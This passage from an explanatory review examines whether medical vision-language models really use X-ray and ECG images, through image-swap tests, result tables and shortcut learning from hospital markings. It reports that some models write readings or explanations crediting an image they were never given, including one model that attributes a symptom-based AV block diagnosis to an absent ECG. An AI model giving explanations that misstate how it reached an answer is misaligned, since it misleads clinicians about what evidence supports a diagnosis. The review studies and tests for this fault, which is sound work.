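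Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a measure that needs no such list. They compare the answers a model gives when shown the real image, a blank image and another patient's image, and count how often it makes claims about the image even though its answer is the same in all three cases. The ECG exam already includes runs without the ECG and with the wrong one, so its developers could calculate a similar measure if they also collected written explanations.

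### Swapping X-rays by what they show

Researchers learn more from swapping images if they control what the new image shows. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding is present. They then made two swaps for each X-ray, first using an X-ray from a patient for whom the answer was the same, then one from a patient for whom it was the opposite. A perfect reader would always keep a correct answer after the first swap and always change it after the second.

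| Model | Changed, same answer still correct (%) | Changed, opposite answer now correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difference between the columns measures how much a model's answers depend on the finding. For Qwen3-VL-32B it is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points, out of a possible 100. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, beating both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, mostly by answering "yes".

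Removing the X-ray would have given less clear results, because models respond differently to a missing image. Gemma declined to answer any question about a finding without an image. Shown a photograph of a cat, it often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen answered anyway and kept 64.3% of its correct answers.

ECG researchers could adopt Lotfinia and colleagues' design. If Oh and colleagues also swapped in ECGs from other patients with the same diagnosis, and scored every answer against the ECG shown, their wrong-ECG runs would separate models that read the new ECG from models that guess. But the design tests only the answer, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not check whether the reasons changed too.

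Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each picture with one that fitted a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned links between pictures and answers. But GPT-5 still chose the answer that fitted the new picture in about half the cases, far more than the 20% expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

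### Hospital markings, and why the remedy depends on the fault

Image classifiers had a similar problem before language models did. Some pneumonia classifiers relied on marks that identified the hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues list other cues, including scanner artefacts and features that correlate with race. Felizzi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee titled "AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal".

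Such shortcuts can go unnoticed until someone tests the classifier at a new hospital. Suppose half the training X-rays come from a hospital where 90% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A classifier that uses only the hospital's mark on the X-ray, labeling the first hospital's patients "pneumonia" and the second's "healthy", is right 90% of the time. It would be just as accurate on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where half the patients have pneumonia and every X-ray has the same unfamiliar mark, the classifier gives every X-ray the same label and is right 50% of the time.

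A shortcut is a fault in how a model reaches its answer, whereas a false explanation is a fault in the text and can accompany an answer that rests on good evidence. Two models could both write reading B, with its wrong QRS duration and misplaced notches, for the patient with left bundle branch block. One might recognise the shape of the QRS complex but measure and locate its details badly. The other might copy the diagnosis that the ECG machine printed on the page and add findings to match.

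| | Recognises the QRS shape | Copies the printed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis when the machine prints nothing | Still right | Often wrong |
| Diagnosis when the machine prints the wrong one | Still right | Wrong |
| Effect of training on exact measurements | More accurate findings | Perhaps more accurate findings, but the same dependence on the printout |
| What would correct the main fault | Training on measurements, or a check of each finding | Training images with the printed diagnosis removed or often wrong |

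Checking the findings against the signal would not distinguish these two models, and correcting only the findings would make the second easier to trust without making it safer. Before deciding what to fix, a developer would need to test the model with the printed diagnosis changed, or at a hospital whose machines don't print one.

Asadi and colleagues describe a safeguard against a related fault, in which a model writes a reading without having been given an image. In a companion study on heart images, a coordinating program compared each model's answer with its answers to altered questions and to questions with no image. The comparison eliminated descriptions of missing images from the system's output and preserved its diagnostic accuracy. It would not necessarily catch a QRS duration reported as 172 ms that should be 148 ms, because a model that measures badly still gives different answers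 for different recordings.

GPT-5-mini's answer about AV block fits neither column of the table. Inferring the block from a patient's symptoms can be sound medicine, and it may work equally well at another hospital. The explanation is wrong because it attributes the diagnosis to an ECG that the model did not have. A doctor who already suspected AV block from the same symptoms would take the reading as independent confirmation, even though it added no new information.
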